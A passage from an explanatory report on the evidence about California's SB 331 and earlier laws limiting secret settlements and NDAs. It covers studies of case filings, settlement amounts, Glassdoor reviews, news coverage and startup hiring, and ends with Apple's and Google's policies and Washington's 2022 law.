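Researchers have barely measured the effects of SB 331 itself. Most have studied the narrower 2018 laws, the STAND Act and SB 1300, which took effect three years before SB 331's main changes. Their results help predict what happens when a ban on secret settlements expands from sex discrimination to race or disability discrimination. They are much less useful for understanding severance pay, which the 2018 laws left largely untouched.

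### Do disputes still settle?

Before the STAND Act passed, CalChamber and seven other business groups warned that it would "crowd the judicial dockets", because defendants who couldn't buy secrecy would have less reason to settle. Some victims' lawyers predicted that restrictions on secrecy would discourage people from coming forward.

*Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) tested both predictions with 262,553 civil cases filed in Los Angeles County between January 2018 and July 2022. Software scanned the first page of each complaint and identified 4,483 cases of the kind the STAND Act covers, such as sexual harassment. It also identified 11,600 that only SB 331 would cover, such as race discrimination, and 14,265 other employment cases, such as wage disputes.

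The researchers measured how STAND Act cases changed between 2018 and 2019, then subtracted the change in cases the law did not affect. For example, filings of STAND Act cases fell by about 4%, while filings of race, disability and similar cases rose by about 5%. The difference, about 8% when calculated from unrounded figures, is the estimated effect of the law. This method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law.

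| Outcome | Estimated effect, using race, disability and similar cases for comparison | Estimated effect, using other employment cases for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cases filed each month | 8% fewer | 12% fewer |
| Share of cases lasting at least 18 months | 0.5 percentage points higher | 5.4 percentage points higher |
| Docket entries per case in the first 18 months | 1.8 fewer | 1.9 fewer |

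These estimates contradict the most dramatic predictions. Workers filed about 90 STAND Act cases a month in 2018, so the estimated drop is seven to eleven cases a month. The law may not have caused even that drop. The 8% estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the 12% estimate is significant only by a lenient test. The #MeToo movement may also have led some people to sue in 2018 instead of 2019.

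The evidence on case length is less reassuring. The increase of 5.4 percentage points in the share of cases lasting at least 18 months is statistically significant, and would make that share about 45% instead of 40%. But the groups were already diverging in 2018, and the pandemic closed courts before many of the 2019 cases reached 18 months. There was no clear effect on the number of docket entries, a rough measure of how hard the parties fought.

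The 2018 cases are also an imperfect "before" group. Whether the STAND Act applies depends on when the parties sign a settlement, so it covered cases filed in 2018 but settled in 2019. If the ban prolonged some of those cases too, the comparison would understate the ban's effect.

Court records usually don't show whether a case settled, so Engstrom and colleagues inferred this from how long cases lasted and how much activity they involved. If most defendants had refused to settle without secrecy, many more cases should have dragged on. The data are good evidence against a collapse in settlements, but they can't rule out a small decline.

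In an earlier study that was less favourable to reform, Blair Bullock and Joni Hersch found that filings of discrimination and harassment cases rose and settlement rates fell after New Mexico restricted secret settlements. But the state provided very little data. Engstrom and colleagues counted only seventeen employment disputes in its arbitration records over more than four years.

#### The first six months of SB 331

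Engstrom and colleagues also examined SB 331, but only its effect on the number of cases filed between January and June 2022. Workers filed about 200 newly covered cases a month in 2021, and filings fell by about 2% in the first half of 2022.

Filings of sex-based cases, which the STAND Act already covered, did not change. Using them as the comparison group suggests that SB 331 reduced filings by about 2%. Filings of other employment cases fell by about 10%, and using those cases instead suggests that SB 331 increased filings by about 9%. A chart in the paper shows this second estimate as a 9% drop, but the averages behind it give an increase. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

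Six months was too short to study how long the new cases lasted. The results show no sign of a large change in filings, but they provide little evidence about whether race and disability cases became harder to settle.

#### Why court filings can't test the prediction about severance

CalChamber's main prediction about SB 331 was that employers would stop offering severance. The court data leave out workers who didn't sue, whether they accepted severance or left without an offer. If employers cut their offers sharply in 2022, some workers might have sued instead, but many others would have had no claim to bring.

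The drop in STAND Act filings could even mean that more employers were buying silence early. The law professor Scott Moss predicted in 2007 that a ban applying only after a worker files would produce a rush to settle beforehand. Fewer lawsuits would fit his prediction, but victims' lawyers also feared that people would stay away from court, and we can't tell from the number of filings which explanation is right.

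Secrecy is also worth less to an employer once a worker has sued, because her complaint is usually public. The employer may then settle without an NDA because it has little left to hide. An employer negotiating severance may still be able to keep the allegation private, so it could value silence much more.

#### What happened to settlement amounts

The evidence on settlement amounts is weaker because Engstrom and colleagues had no figures to analyse. They interviewed 22 lawyers for about twenty minutes each. Of the fifteen who gave a definite answer about whether the STAND Act had weakened claimants' bargaining position, only one, a defence lawyer, thought it had. That lawyer estimated that it reduced settlements in "maybe 10%" of cases.

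The other defence lawyers had little reason to play down the harm from a law that business groups had opposed, so their answers are worth taking seriously. But the researchers contacted 87 lawyers, and those who agreed to talk may not be typical. Several plaintiffs' lawyers said settlements had grown, but mainly for other reasons, such as #MeToo and larger jury verdicts. Settlements might have grown even more if victims could still have been paid to stay silent.

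Stanford Law School's *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026), a policy brief based on the study, overstates this evidence. It reports that all but one of the lawyers agreed that settlement amounts had not dropped, when in fact several had given no definite answer.

### Do workers say more?

The best evidence on speech comes from Glassdoor, a website where people review their current and former employers. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) studies reviews from before and after three states stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct. A 2022 draft, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, identifies the laws as California's SB 1300, New Jersey's S121 and Illinois's SB 75. All three took effect between January 2019 and January 2020, so the study does not measure the effects of SB 331.

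The researchers compared these states with others. They also compared industries where NDAs are common with industries where they are rarer. About 70% of workers in professional, scientific and technical services have an NDA, compared with 41% in construction. If the laws encouraged people to speak by weakening NDAs, reviews should have changed more in professional services than in construction.

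They did change more in industries with many NDAs. Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives the published results:

- The average employer rating fell by about 6%.
- Mentions of harassment rose by 24%.
- The section for an employer's disadvantages became about 8% longer, while the section for its advantages did not change.
- Advice to management rose by 6%.

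Reviewers also became less likely to hide details about themselves, which suggests they feared retaliation less. If they had just become keener to write reviews in general, the positive section would probably have grown longer too.

Sockin and colleagues thought reviews had probably worsened because people were reporting bad experiences they would previously have kept quiet about, rather than because workplaces had become worse. The published results fit this explanation. Ratings fell mostly at companies that already had low ratings, and the gap between good and bad employers widened. This supports the argument that silence harms people outside the contract, since job seekers could now tell more easily which employers to avoid.

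However, the new legal rights may not explain the whole change. News coverage of NDAs peaked shortly before and during the passage of these laws, and the 2022 draft attributed 20–30% of the effects on ratings and anonymity to that coverage. A law that received less attention might have smaller effects. SB 331 partly addresses this by requiring a notice in many agreements, but nobody has measured whether workers read or understand it.

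Workers also seem to have spoken to reporters more. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, compared companies based in California, New Jersey and Illinois with companies based elsewhere, using data from 2018 to 2021. California's STAND Act and SB 1300 both took effect during this period, but the data end before SB 331's main changes.

After the laws took effect, journalists published more articles about companies in the three states, and more of those articles cited employees or anonymous sources. The additional articles covered subjects such as lawsuits, crime and corporate responsibility. Coverage of earnings and other financial news did not change, which is consistent with laws that protected disclosures of misconduct but not of trade secrets.

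This evidence is less direct than the Glassdoor reviews. An anonymous source isn't necessarily an employee, and a company based in California may have most of its workers in other states. The increase came from large companies and those that already got a lot of press. A worker at a small restaurant may have gained the same right to speak but found no reporter interested in her story.

Neither study shows what happened to people who signed settlements. The evidence about them comes mainly from lawyers whom Engstrom and colleagues interviewed. Even before the STAND Act, companies rarely sued people for breaking NDAs, but clients still feared it. Some also couldn't explain to a new employer why they had left their last job. One plaintiffs' lawyer called the change "a tremendous relief". The researchers did not survey the workers, so it is unclear how many felt this way or used their freedom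 to speak.

### Did employers change their practices?

Some employers kept putting NDAs in covered settlements after the STAND Act banned them. Lawyers in seven of Engstrom and colleagues' interviews suggested there was a meaningful amount of this. One plaintiffs' lawyer said a client could "just sign the thing" because a court would not enforce it. A client who forgets that advice may stay silent anyway.

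Other lawyers tried to avoid the law by stating in the settlement that another state's law governed it. Engstrom and colleagues thought this was legally mistaken. They did not find evidence of widespread disobedience, and many of the lawyers they interviewed had not seen employers break the rules.

By late 2026, no widely reported court ruling or state enforcement action had applied SB 331's 2021 amendments, so the exception for settlements of internal complaints remains untested. Workers may have used the act successfully in private negotiations, but these would leave little public evidence.

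Changes in federal law also make it harder to measure SB 331's effect on severance agreements. In February 2023, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law, ruled that employers could not offer severance agreements with broad confidentiality terms, even to workers without a union. The ruling partly exempted supervisors. A company that rewrote its severance agreements that year might have been responding to the federal ruling instead of SB 331.

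#### Hiring at startups

Employers could also respond to these laws by changing whom they hire. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, studied more than 50,000 venture-backed startups from 2014 to 2022. After fourteen states passed laws weakening NDAs about sexual harassment, startups there hired about 8% fewer women than startups elsewhere. Hiring of men did not clearly change. Because most startups hire few people, this amounts to roughly one fewer woman hired a year for every eleven or twelve companies.

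The decline was largest for junior women and at small or mostly male startups. The researchers concluded that these companies saw hiring women as a greater legal and reputational risk once victims could speak publicly. But startups in the same states promoted more women to management, and more of their male managers left. Some companies may have avoided hiring women, while others dealt with the men who mistreated women.

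This is a serious possible harm, but the study does not show that SB 331 caused it. For California, Chen and colleagues used the date of the STAND Act rather than SB 331. The estimated decline grew to about 12% when they excluded startups based in California and New York, so the overall figure is a poor estimate of the effect in California.

The study also treats very different laws alike. According to Stanford Law School, New York lets the parties keep the facts secret if the complainant prefers it, and Arizona voids NDAs only when the government is a party. Arizona's law therefore seems unlikely to make a private startup afraid to hire women. The study did not measure whether employers became less willing to hire Black or disabled workers, although SB 331 extended the ban on secret settlements to their discrimination claims.

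#### Apple and Google

Ozoma also pressed technology companies to extend SB 331's protections to workers outside California, and Google did so. She worked with investors on a shareholder proposal asking Apple to report on the risks of contract terms that conceal harassment and discrimination. Shareholders narrowly approved the proposal in March 2022, despite opposition from Apple's board. That December, Apple committed to letting workers discuss unlawful conduct at work.

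These changes could reach workers whose own states offered no similar protection. They also show that at least two very large employers, Apple and Google, thought they could manage without this kind of secrecy, which weakens the claim that employers need it. But these companies can absorb bad publicity more easily than a small business can. A company can reverse a voluntary policy, so a worker is safer if the promise is in her contract.

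#### Washington's 2022 law

Washington State passed its own Silenced No More Act, H.B. 1795, in March 2022. Ozoma influenced it less directly than the California act, which she had helped to pass and which gave the Washington bill its name. Two other former technology workers, Chelsey Glasson of Google and Cher Scarlett of Apple, campaigned publicly for the Washington bill.

Washington's law goes further than California's. It covers settlements whether or not the worker has filed a claim, so an engineer who complains only to human resources can still talk about race discrimination after she settles. She can also seek at least $10,000 in damages if her employer breaks the law, without proving that she lost that much.

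The law also voided older promises of silence if workers had made them when they were hired or during their employment. It did not affect existing settlements, so a similar law in California would not have freed Ozoma either.
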